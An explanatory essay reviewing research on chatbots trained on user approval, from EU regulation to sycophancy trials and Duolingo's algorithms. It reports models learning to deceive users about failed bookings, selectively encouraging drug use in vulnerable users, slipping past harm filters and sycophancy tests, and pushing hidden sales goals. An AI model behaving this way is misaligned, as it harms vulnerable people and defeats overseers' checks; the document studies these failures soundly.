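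Critics disagree about whether the act goes too far or not far enough. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that the Commission has confused addiction with engagement. It argues that books and television might also be addictive by the same definition. The complaint about the word is fair, and regulators will have trouble deciding how much use is excessive. But it is a weaker objection to an off switch, because a person can want a chatbot to stop pleading with them without having a disorder, and people who enjoy the pleading can leave it on.

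In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. This seems the stronger criticism for companion apps, because the people most attached to a companion are probably the least likely to turn off the feature that attaches them. If few people turn it off, the developer also keeps collecting nearly all its training data from people who left it on.

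Neither proposal is law yet. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the second proposal, which would apply 12 months after it entered into force. If it passes, what developers must do to comply will depend on how their companion works. Chai's 2023 chatbot would have been easy to fix, because the app could have skipped the reward model and sent the first reply the chatbot generated. If a model has learned the same behaviour in its weights, there is no separate feature to switch off, so its developer would have to suppress the behaviour with instructions or filters, or train another model without it.

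## An experiment with simulated vulnerable users

The audit of companion apps couldn't show whether training on user data had taught them to plead with users to stay. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to test directly whether rewarding a chatbot for user approval can teach it to manipulate people. The paper came out about six months before ChatGPT's April 2025 update.

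### Training on simulated approval

The experiment used four settings. In the first, people with problems such as gambling or drug use talk to a therapy chatbot. In the second, a chatbot tries to book tickets or a restaurant table using software that always fails, and the user can't see the error. In the third, people ask whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the fourth, people ask political questions that reveal their own views. A language model wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations.

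The chatbot was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these situations at first. After each answer, a second language model played the user and rated the answer from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that this second model gave to each:

reward = Σ k × P(rating = k)

If it gave a 50% chance to an 8 and a 50% chance to a 9, the reward was 8.5. Real users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, so the researchers kept only 20 of every 160 conversations, counting the ten with the highest rewards as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down.

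They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs of answers to compare. The new version talked to new simulated users, and the cycle repeated, so the training data stayed on-policy, meaning it came from the latest version of the chatbot.

When every user would reward harmful answers, the chatbot began giving them within a few rounds. It told users it had made bookings when it hadn't, agreed with extreme political opinions, and left out the drawbacks of risky behaviour. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

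### Targeting 2% of users

Most people in therapy don't want a therapist to endorse their addiction, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to answers that validated what they wanted to do, while the rest preferred answers that helped them change. The chatbot saw background notes on each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

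Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving properly with the other 98%. The gameable users fared almost as badly as when they were the majority.

In one comparison, the researchers gave a model trained with 10% gameable users two versions of the same man. He had been off methamphetamine for three days, was exhausted, and asked whether to take a little to get through the week at work. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him that he needed the drug to keep his job. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model praised him for staying clean and challenged his belief that he needed the drug.

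The arithmetic of the reward explains the selectivity. Suppose that endorsing a harmful plan raises a gameable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. If q is the probability that this user is gameable, endorsement raises the expected rating when

4q > 3(1 − q)

which means when q is above 43%. With no information about the user, q is 2% and endorsement doesn't pay. But if the user's notes contain a phrase that is 100 times as common among gameable users, q rises to 67%, and it does. Training that rewards a chatbot for adapting to each person will reward this adaptation too.

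The clue can be unrelated to vulnerability. In a follow-up in which half the users were gameable, the only difference in their notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described gullibility. In another version, both groups began with identical information, and the chatbot had to work out from the conversation who was gameable. It made more mistakes in this version, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

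This is easy to miss in an average over all users. In the invented example below, training makes a chatbot more careful with most people while teaching it to exploit a few.

| Users | Share of users | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 2% | 3% | 90% |
| Everyone else | 98% | 3% | 1% |
| All | 100% | 3% | 2.8% |

A developer who tracked only the overall rate would conclude that the chatbot had become slightly safer. But with 100 million users, two million people would be getting harmful answers nine times out of ten. The average rating would also seem to show a small improvement, since a 4-point rise in vulnerable users' ratings would raise it by 0.08.

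In a blog post about the experiment, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. A model can learn about Paris without Paris making up 5% of its training data. If they are right, pooling makes the problem worse, because a large service gets many examples even from a tiny minority of users.

### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into each round of training. It didn't help much, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data.

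The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filtering, including one that used the rejected answers as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and none solved the problem in every setting.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from the ones that passed. For example, a judge might remove any answer that scores above 2 on a five-point scale of harm. If users prefer answers that score 1.9 to answers that score 1.2, training still favours more indulgent answers, and later versions of the chatbot can give answers that score well above 2. By the end, the judge was rejecting almost all therapy conversations, so a developer who monitored the rejection rate would at least have had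 a clear warning.

The booking chatbot gave less warning. The judge could see that the software had failed, and the researchers had told the judge that hiding an error from the user was deception. The chatbot stopped claiming false successes and started talking users out of booking. It told one user who wanted film festival tickets that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. The judge often let such answers through. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the results, Carroll (2024) compares the process to whack-a-mole, because the reward for manipulation remains after a developer blocks one form of it.

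### What standard tests missed

The researchers gave the trained models two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different answer. The other checks whether the model praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to have written it.

Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores of therapy models that remained harmful, so a developer relying on these tests might have thought the safety training had worked.

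This makes sense, because a quiz question contains no sign that the person asking is vulnerable. A reader of the blog post suggested adding such signs to the tests. One of the researchers replied that this would probably detect some of the harmful behaviour but not all of it. The check seems easy and worthwhile, but a developer would need some idea of which signs the model had learned to use, and these could include ones nobody would think to test, such as a favourite colour.

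A model's written reasoning could mislead a person or program checking it for bad intentions. When the researchers had the therapy model reason in writing before answering, the reasoning occasionally included an intention to exploit the user, but it usually justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. In one extreme test, the notes included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user, and the model's written conclusion was that the doctors were wrong. The training had never involved written reasoning, so this habit came from rewarding the answers alone. These justifications are weak evidence about the model's motives, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches an answer.

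### When a system can change its users

A system rewarded for people's future reactions can also increase its reward by changing those people. If fans of one kind of video are easier to please than everyone else, a video feed can raise its reward by turning more viewers into fans.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, give a general name to the effect. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. If x stands for a user and y for what that user clicks, the shift can take two forms:

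- P(x) changes, meaning that different people use the system. Inflammatory news might drive moderate readers away and leave an audience whose clicks are easier to predict.
- P(y | x) changes, meaning that the same person wants different things. Someone who has seen a false story before tends to find it more believable, and may click on more like it.

According to Krueger and colleagues, a system has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever doing so would improve its score. They call the incentive revealed if the system would learn to act on it given unlimited capacity and training, and hidden if it still wouldn't. For example, a recommender that learns only from the next click may never connect today's recommendation with a change in the user's taste next month.

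A seemingly harmless change to training can reveal the incentive. Krueger and colleagues trained several simulated news recommenders at once and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Each recommender still learned only from immediate results, but the selection favoured those that had made their users easier to predict. With this selection, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further. The researchers tried to prevent this by rotating recommenders among different groups of users, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in very simple tests but not in the news simulation.

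Choosing which version to release by A/B testing retention could similarly favour a chatbot that makes people more dependent, even if it was trained only on immediate ratings.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to measure a shift in preferences. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item the user chooses as another list, xₜ. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item's value to the user, uₜ · xₜ. The size of the shift is

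D = Σₜ E[ uₜ · xₜ − uₜ(safe) · xₜ ]

uₜ(safe) stands for the preferences the user would have had after a change the designer considers acceptable, and E is an average over possible outcomes. D is large when users value what they chose much more than they would have with the preferences uₜ(safe).

Suppose a user values documentaries at 3 and angry political clips at 1. A feed gradually changes these values to 1 and 5, then shows a clip. The user now values the clip at 5, compared with 3 for a documentary before, so engagement has gone up. But by the user's original preferences the clip is worth only 1, so the shift adds 4 to D.

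For the safe preferences, Carroll and colleagues use either the user's initial preferences or "natural" ones, which they define as those the user would develop with a recommender that picked items at random. They tested three recommenders on simulated users:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
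| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement had the most engaged users, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by those users' original preferences. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight, but few commercial platforms would agree. They also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. It therefore shows that the measure can detect a shift in preferences, but not how often real recommenders cause one.

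Neither set of safe preferences is a satisfactory standard. If initial preferences are the standard, a service that teaches somebody to love opera would count as suspicious. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight natural definitions of what it would mean to serve a person whose preferences can change. Each definition either risks permitting undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. A person may rate the same outcome differently before and after their preferences change, and no measurement can settle which rating should count.

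In the experiment with gameable users, the chatbot exploited weaknesses that users already had, which Williams and colleagues call "feedback gaming". The experiment doesn't show a chatbot changing what people want. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and when the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. The evidence for the theory of preference change therefore still comes mainly from simulated recommenders.

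### Would this happen in a real product?

An obvious objection is that the experiment's design determined its result, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward validation and the chatbot learned to validate them. The researchers concede that some details are unrealistic, such as booking software that never works, and they don't claim to estimate how often manipulation occurs in real products.

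This objection is right about the rates of harm but doesn't account for the other findings. Nobody told the chatbot to treat the two groups differently, and the filters worked less well than the researchers expected. The result requires only that some people reward harmful answers and that the chatbot can recognise them, not that typical users behave like the simulated ones.

Every simulated conversation got a score, but real feedback is much sparser. Users of Meta AI left a heart on about one message in a thousand. If vulnerable people rarely rate anything, or rate inconsistently, it will be harder for a chatbot to learn what pleases them. The background notes also made the two groups unusually easy to tell apart, although a chatbot that remembers past conversations may have similar information.

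Commercial chatbots also learn from several rewards combined. If user ratings have a weight of 0.2 and a safety model's scores have a weight of 0.8, a harmful answer that gains 4 points from the user but loses 10 from the safety model has a total 7.2 points lower. A good safety reward could therefore prevent the worst behaviour in the experiment, but it can penalise only the harm it detects. If the safety model does not penalise a gentle suggestion not to book, and the user's rating again adds 4 points, the total rises by 0.8. Mixed rewards would probably make blatant harm rare but leave subtler manipulation in place, much as filtering did in the booking setting.

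### Newer models and real users

A follow-up by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models in three of the same settings, with half of the simulated users gameable. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm), but more when users asked for advice about risky behaviour (+0.81) or politics (+0.72). Telling the models that they were therapists seems to have made the larger ones more cautious. Without that role, the larger models were better at detecting that a user wanted validation and supplying it.

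Most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy test did for the advice setting, but not for therapy.

The follow-up also suggests that the training method matters more than Williams and colleagues thought. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to each prompt, so training could reinforce only what a model already said fairly often. In the original experiment, a single harmful answer could enter the training data by beating answers to many other prompts. In the therapy setting, two models without safety training became much more harmful than the safety-trained versions of the same models. Safety training can therefore provide protection, at least under some training methods. But these users were also simulated, and half of them were gameable, so the experiment didn't retest the 2% result.

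Experiments with people confirm parts of the mechanism. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After training on a reward for human approval, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a text and by 18.3% on programming problems. The participants were ordinary people short of time, so a user doesn't have to be gullible to reward a bad answer.

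The best evidence from a live product comes from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be over 300,000 a day. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those that risked distorting a person's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. People who come for validation may rate more generously, so the risky answers may not have caused the higher ratings.

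Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers did not change the rate of risky ones much. This supports the objection that a mixed reward is safer than raw approval, but the reward model also did little to reduce the problem.

Newer models can exploit users' vulnerability without training on user feedback, if a business tells them what to sell. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden sales goals and had simulated customers mention a personal difficulty. Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money troubles to push the goal. One told an airline customer that, with money so tight, they should take a $150 voucher, although a $420 refund was available. But GPT-6.1-sol, one of the newest models in the test, pushed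 the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, so the behaviour isn't inevitable in capable models.

The study also helps explain why filters struggle. General-purpose language models asked to spot exploitative replies averaged at most 62% accuracy, compared with 79% for small models trained for the task. Users may not notice the manipulation either. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers built on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they rated the advisers as helpful.

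One proposed remedy is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (2025) uses a language model to simulate what happens after the user acts on the chatbot's advice. The user, or another model standing in for the user, gives feedback only after seeing the simulated outcome. This should work well against a false booking, because the customer would find out that there was no table. It would work less well against a chatbot that had changed what the customer wanted, because the person giving the later rating would already have the new preferences.

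## Whether users rate highly what is good for them

The simulated users in the previous experiment rewarded harmful answers because the researchers had told them to. Real users get no such instructions, and training on their ratings would be fairly safe if they mostly gave high ratings to answers that served them well. They often do when they can check the result, as with a spreadsheet formula that either works or returns an error. Advice about a quarrel is harder to judge, because the user wants to be in the right and the chatbot has only the user's account.

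### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people. The work appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in the journal *Science* the following March. The researchers used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. They measured

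endorsement rate = answers endorsing the user's action / answers explicitly endorsing or not endorsing it

On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points, or about 87% in total. Forum members had voted that all 2,000 Reddit posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

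The last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the rate leaves out answers in which the model took no explicit side. For the typical model, the rate covered only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. If the model endorsed 47% of those, it explicitly endorsed about a tenth of the full set.

The comparison with people is also debatable. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng, questioned the methods used by Cheng and colleagues, who conceded in their reply that any single human baseline is imperfect. They had used the judgements of strangers with no stake in the dispute, which is a reasonable standard for a chatbot that people treat as a neutral adviser. A user's close friends might have been more or less forgiving.

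Agreement can be hard to recognise, because the models rarely said outright that the user was right. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

### Experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute for which the Reddit forum's voters had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effects of the agreeable version, in points on a seven-point scale.

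| | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who got criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got agreement.

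The first experiment varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, which made no detectable difference to people's judgement of the dispute. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but its agreement influenced them just as much.

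Training can amplify the small differences in quality ratings. Suppose a company used the ratings from the third experiment as its reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, weighted by β = 0.2. The 0.46-point advantage would multiply the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(0.46/0.2), or about ten.

Because answers were randomly assigned, the experiments show that receiving agreement rather than criticism caused these differences, at least over the few minutes they covered. They don't show that agreement was always the worse advice. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had already judged the user to be in the wrong, but nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have been right not to apologise.

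The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so the difference might have arisen because criticism made people more willing to apologise, rather than because agreement made them less willing. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. The questions differed from Cheng's, but the result suggests that criticism accounts for part of the effect.

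People's intentions after one chat may also differ from what they do. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises research in which people who talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. But another experiment found that few people adopted moral advice when the chatbot justified it badly.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial, in which 1,364 Americans got a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic group consistently found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, and felt better after them.

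But the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This is a small effect on an exploratory measure, and participants didn't spend less time with other people or differ in emotional well-being. Still, a developer who looked only at ratings of each conversation would have seen favourable results for three weeks and missed the lower social satisfaction.

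In a separate test, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In these experiments, the researchers wrote the chatbots' instructions and steered people towards difficult topics. Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use instead, with 1.5 million consumer conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of risk:

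- Reality distortion: the chatbot confirms a false or doubtful belief, for instance that colleagues are secretly spying on the user.
- Value judgement distortion: the user lets the chatbot decide moral questions, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending messages to a partner that the chatbot wrote word for word.

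Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

These figures depend on a model's ratings of the text. The ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and even a low error rate can distort the count of something rare. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the 0.076% would be mistakes.

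The text also can't show what a user really values. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message may be giving up their own judgement or may just write badly. Sharma and colleagues therefore call most of what they measured "potential" disempowerment. A reader of *disempowerment patterns in real world ai usage*, Anthropic's post about the study, asked how to score good advice that slowly weakens a person's habit of deciding for themselves, a question that can't be answered from single conversations.

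The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened. These were rarer still. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have taken an action that didn't reflect their values in 0.018%. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying "it wasn't me".

In the sample of rated conversations, risky ones got a higher share of thumbs-up for all three kinds of risk and across subjects. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief also got more thumbs-up than average. But ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't their own. This is partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret as a sign of such cases. Still, the results suggest that ratings can help detect harm only when users notice it, and that users may even rate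 a harmful conversation highly when they don't notice the harm.

Users rated whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues fill this gap by giving different answers to similar people facing the same kind of dispute. The two studies have different weaknesses, and both suggest that ratings favour agreement on personal matters. This fits what happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up data.

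The finding that Anthropic's reward model barely changed the rate of risky answers comes from 360 artificial conversations, which the researchers selected because Claude was likely to respond badly. The model that graded the answers was also unreliable. It sometimes gave identical advice different grades because one version added a phrase like "but you know best", so a chatbot trained on these grades might learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

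### Does heavy use make people lonely?

If ratings can mislead, a company might instead treat heavy use of its chatbot as a warning. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and MIT that people often cite as evidence that heavy use is harmful. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups.

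The researchers didn't randomise how long people talked. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. Those who talked for longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels.

That adjustment can't account for events during the four weeks. Suppose 900 participants have an ordinary month, talk to ChatGPT for 5 minutes a day and stay at 2.2 on the four-point loneliness scale. The other 81 go through a break-up, which raises their loneliness from 2.2 to 2.8, and they talk to ChatGPT for 12 minutes a day because they have nobody else to talk to. Heavy users then end the trial lonelier than light users who began at the same level, even though the chatbot didn't cause the increase.

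The randomised part of the trial is more reassuring. People given the engaging voice talked for 6.16 minutes a day and those given text for 4.35, so the voice increased use by about 42%. But after the researchers adjusted for time spent, the engaging-voice group was slightly less lonely than the text group. The adjustment makes this comparison harder to interpret, because the voice itself affected how long people talked, but the result doesn't suggest that the more engaging design made people lonelier.

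Loneliness also fell slightly over the trial as a whole. But every participant had a chatbot, so there was no group without one to show whether the season caused the change. A better way to test heavy use would be to randomly assign some people a daily time limit and compare them with people who had none.

Heavy use could still harm some people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion analysis of over three million conversations, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signals. A trial in which people talked for an average of five minutes a day provides little evidence about these users.

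### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

A company that gives less weight to a thumbs-up on a comforting answer is telling adults that they are wrong about what they want from a conversation, and many people would reasonably object. Someone whose father has just died may want comfort, know that they want it, and give a comforting answer a thumbs-up for that reason.

Sharma and colleagues regard values as something each person has to discover, and write that a chatbot can disempower users by substituting its own value judgements for theirs, even if the intention is good. They don't treat deference as harmful in itself, and allow that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

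Expert raters have limits and biases of their own. They read one side of a story about people they will never meet, and they don't bear the consequences if the advice is wrong. Lawyers may prefer cautious answers, and therapists may look for a deeper problem when the user wanted a quick reply. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that even the verdicts they used, which came from Reddit voters, may reflect the norms of a particular population.

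These are good reasons for a company not to impose its own view of how people should live, but weaker reasons for trusting thumbs-up ratings. Participants in Cheng's experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they weren't knowingly choosing flattery over candour. Advice about a conflict also affects people who can't rate it, such as the girlfriend in Stanford's example. Pooled learning also spreads the effects of these ratings to users who would prefer to be told when they are wrong.

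Counting every thumbs-up isn't neutral either, because it puts the user's opinion a few seconds after reading an answer ahead of the same user's opinion a month later. A company can avoid much of the paternalism by asking the user again later instead of asking an expert.

### Later ratings, regret, written principles and outcomes

Researchers have tested later ratings in a simplified form. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers who couldn't see the products' specifications. They scored how well each shopper really did:

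U = −1 if the purchase lacks the feature the shopper needs

U = 0 if the shopper buys nothing

U = lowest suitable price / price paid, if the purchase has the feature

A shopper who pays $2,000 when a suitable television was available for $1,500 has a U of 0.75. When the researchers trained a chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the average U fell below zero, so shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked. When raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving their ratings, satisfaction and U both rose. False promises no longer earned higher ratings, because the simulated outcome didn't depend on what the chatbot had said about the television.

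The method also did better in a study with human participants, but a language model produced the ratings used for training. A television's resolution is also easy to check, whereas in the Claude conversations where users adopted false beliefs and acted on them, most still held those beliefs at the end. If asked again a month later, such users might give another thumbs-up.

Asking people whether they regret a choice goes further than asking them later how satisfied they are, because it invites them to consider what else they could have done. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging an AI system by whether the person, looking back, endorses the whole course of events, but it doesn't say how to find that out. *RLHS* measured regret in its study with people but didn't use it as the reward. Asking about regret also misses some bad outcomes, since someone who never learns that a friend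 was waiting for an apology has no reason to regret keeping quiet.

Companies can also prompt users to reflect before collecting their preferences. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a language model lead the user through a dialogue about their values and builds a reward from that dialogue. It draws on consumer research in which people who considered the trade-offs expressed more stable preferences. The dialogue takes far more effort than YouTube's satisfaction surveys, and few users would do it often.

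Written principles don't require users to do anything. Developers already use them widely, often by generating training examples from a document that describes how the model should behave. Outsiders can read such a document and object to it, which they can't do with a reward model. But principles are the most open to the charge of paternalism, because the company writes them. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the sycophantic April 2025 update, so a rule does little unless the company also tests whether the model follows it. None of the studies here isolates the effect of written principles on users' welfare.

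Outcome measures, such as loneliness or satisfaction with friendships, come closest to what matters. Fang et al. and Ibrahim et al. used them to evaluate chatbots, not to train them. They would make a poor reward for individual answers, because nobody can tell which of a month's conversations made a person lonelier, but they are much better suited to deciding whether to release a new version. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a difference of d standard deviations takes about 16/d² people per version. Ibrahim et al. found a drop in social satisfaction of 0.2 standard deviations, which a test would need about 400 people per version and three weeks to detect. A company that updates its chatbot every couple of months could run such a test, although it would need a much larger trial to detect severe harm to a few people.

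## Time spent and learning in language apps and AI tutors

Learning is easier to measure than loneliness or satisfaction with friendships. A test can show what somebody has learned, regardless of whether they enjoyed the lessons or how often they opened the app. Education therefore allows a fairly clean comparison between how much people use a product and how much they learn from it.

The language-learning company Duolingo has described two systems that learn from its users' pooled records. One estimates when a learner will forget a word, and the other picks the reminder most likely to bring a learner back to the app.

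### Predicting when a learner will forget a word

Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, introduced Duolingo's method, half-life regression. It assumes that memory fades exponentially:

p = 2^(−d/h)

Here p is the chance that the learner remembers the word, d is the number of days since they last practised it, and h is the half-life of the memory in days. If h is 4, the learner has a 71% chance of remembering the word after two days, 50% after four and 25% after eight.

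The half-life depends on the learner's history with the word. Duolingo originally used the Leitner system, a flashcard method that doubles the half-life after each correct answer and halves it after each mistake. Five correct answers and two mistakes give a half-life of 2^(5−2), or 8 days. Half-life regression also raises 2 to the power of a weighted sum, but Duolingo fits the weights to data, using 12.9 million records from two weeks of use. Each record shows how often a learner got a word right in a session and how long it had been since they last saw the word.

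This is a good training signal because recall in the next session is a small test of memory. Training does not reward the model for keeping people in the app.

The new model's predicted recall rates were off by an average of 12.8 percentage points on records that Duolingo had kept out of training, compared with 23.5 for the Leitner system. Always predicting the overall average of 85.9% would have been off by 17.5 points, so the Leitner system did worse than a constant guess. But the new model was no better than the Leitner system at picking out the words a learner was about to forget. Given one word that a learner had remembered and one they had forgotten, it ranked them correctly 53.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the Leitner system and 50% for random guessing.

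Duolingo then tested the model on live users, measuring how many came back the next day to do the same kind of activity.

| Comparison | Any activity | New lessons | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life regression against Leitner | +0.3% | +0.3% | −7.3% |
| Half-life regression without word-specific weights, against the version with them | +12.0% | +1.7% | +9.5% |

The first experiment lasted six weeks and involved just under a million learners. Only the fall in practice was statistically significant, and it may have been a good sign, because many learners had said they practised just to keep their progress display gold and that the sessions didn't review what they needed. Duolingo released the new model, partly because of favourable comments.

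Months later, active learners complained that some words faded from the display however often they practised them. The model had learned misleading weights for those words. Duolingo removed the word-specific weights and ran the second experiment, with 3.3 million learners over two weeks.

According to the paper's abstract, half-life regression improved daily engagement by 12%. That gain came from removing part of the model, and it counted forum posts and volunteer translations as well as study. Duolingo had trained the model to predict recall but evaluated it on return visits, and neither experiment tested whether anyone had learned more.

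### Choosing a reminder

The other system optimises return visits directly. Duolingo used to pick each day's practice reminder at random from a pool of prewritten messages. Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* describes how the company replaced this with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among the same messages and gradually learns which ones lead users to complete a lesson. The company started with the results of about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days.

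The full name of the method is a "sleeping, recovering bandit". An option is asleep when it isn't available, for example because the reminder makes sense only on Mondays or only for learners who have bet on keeping up a streak of daily practice. This makes it hard to compare reminders fairly. Suppose 80% of learners complete a lesson after a reminder that goes only to people with long streaks, while 30% do so after a general reminder. If 82% of the people with long streaks complete a lesson after other reminders, the streak reminder works slightly worse for them than the others do. Duolingo therefore compares each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner.

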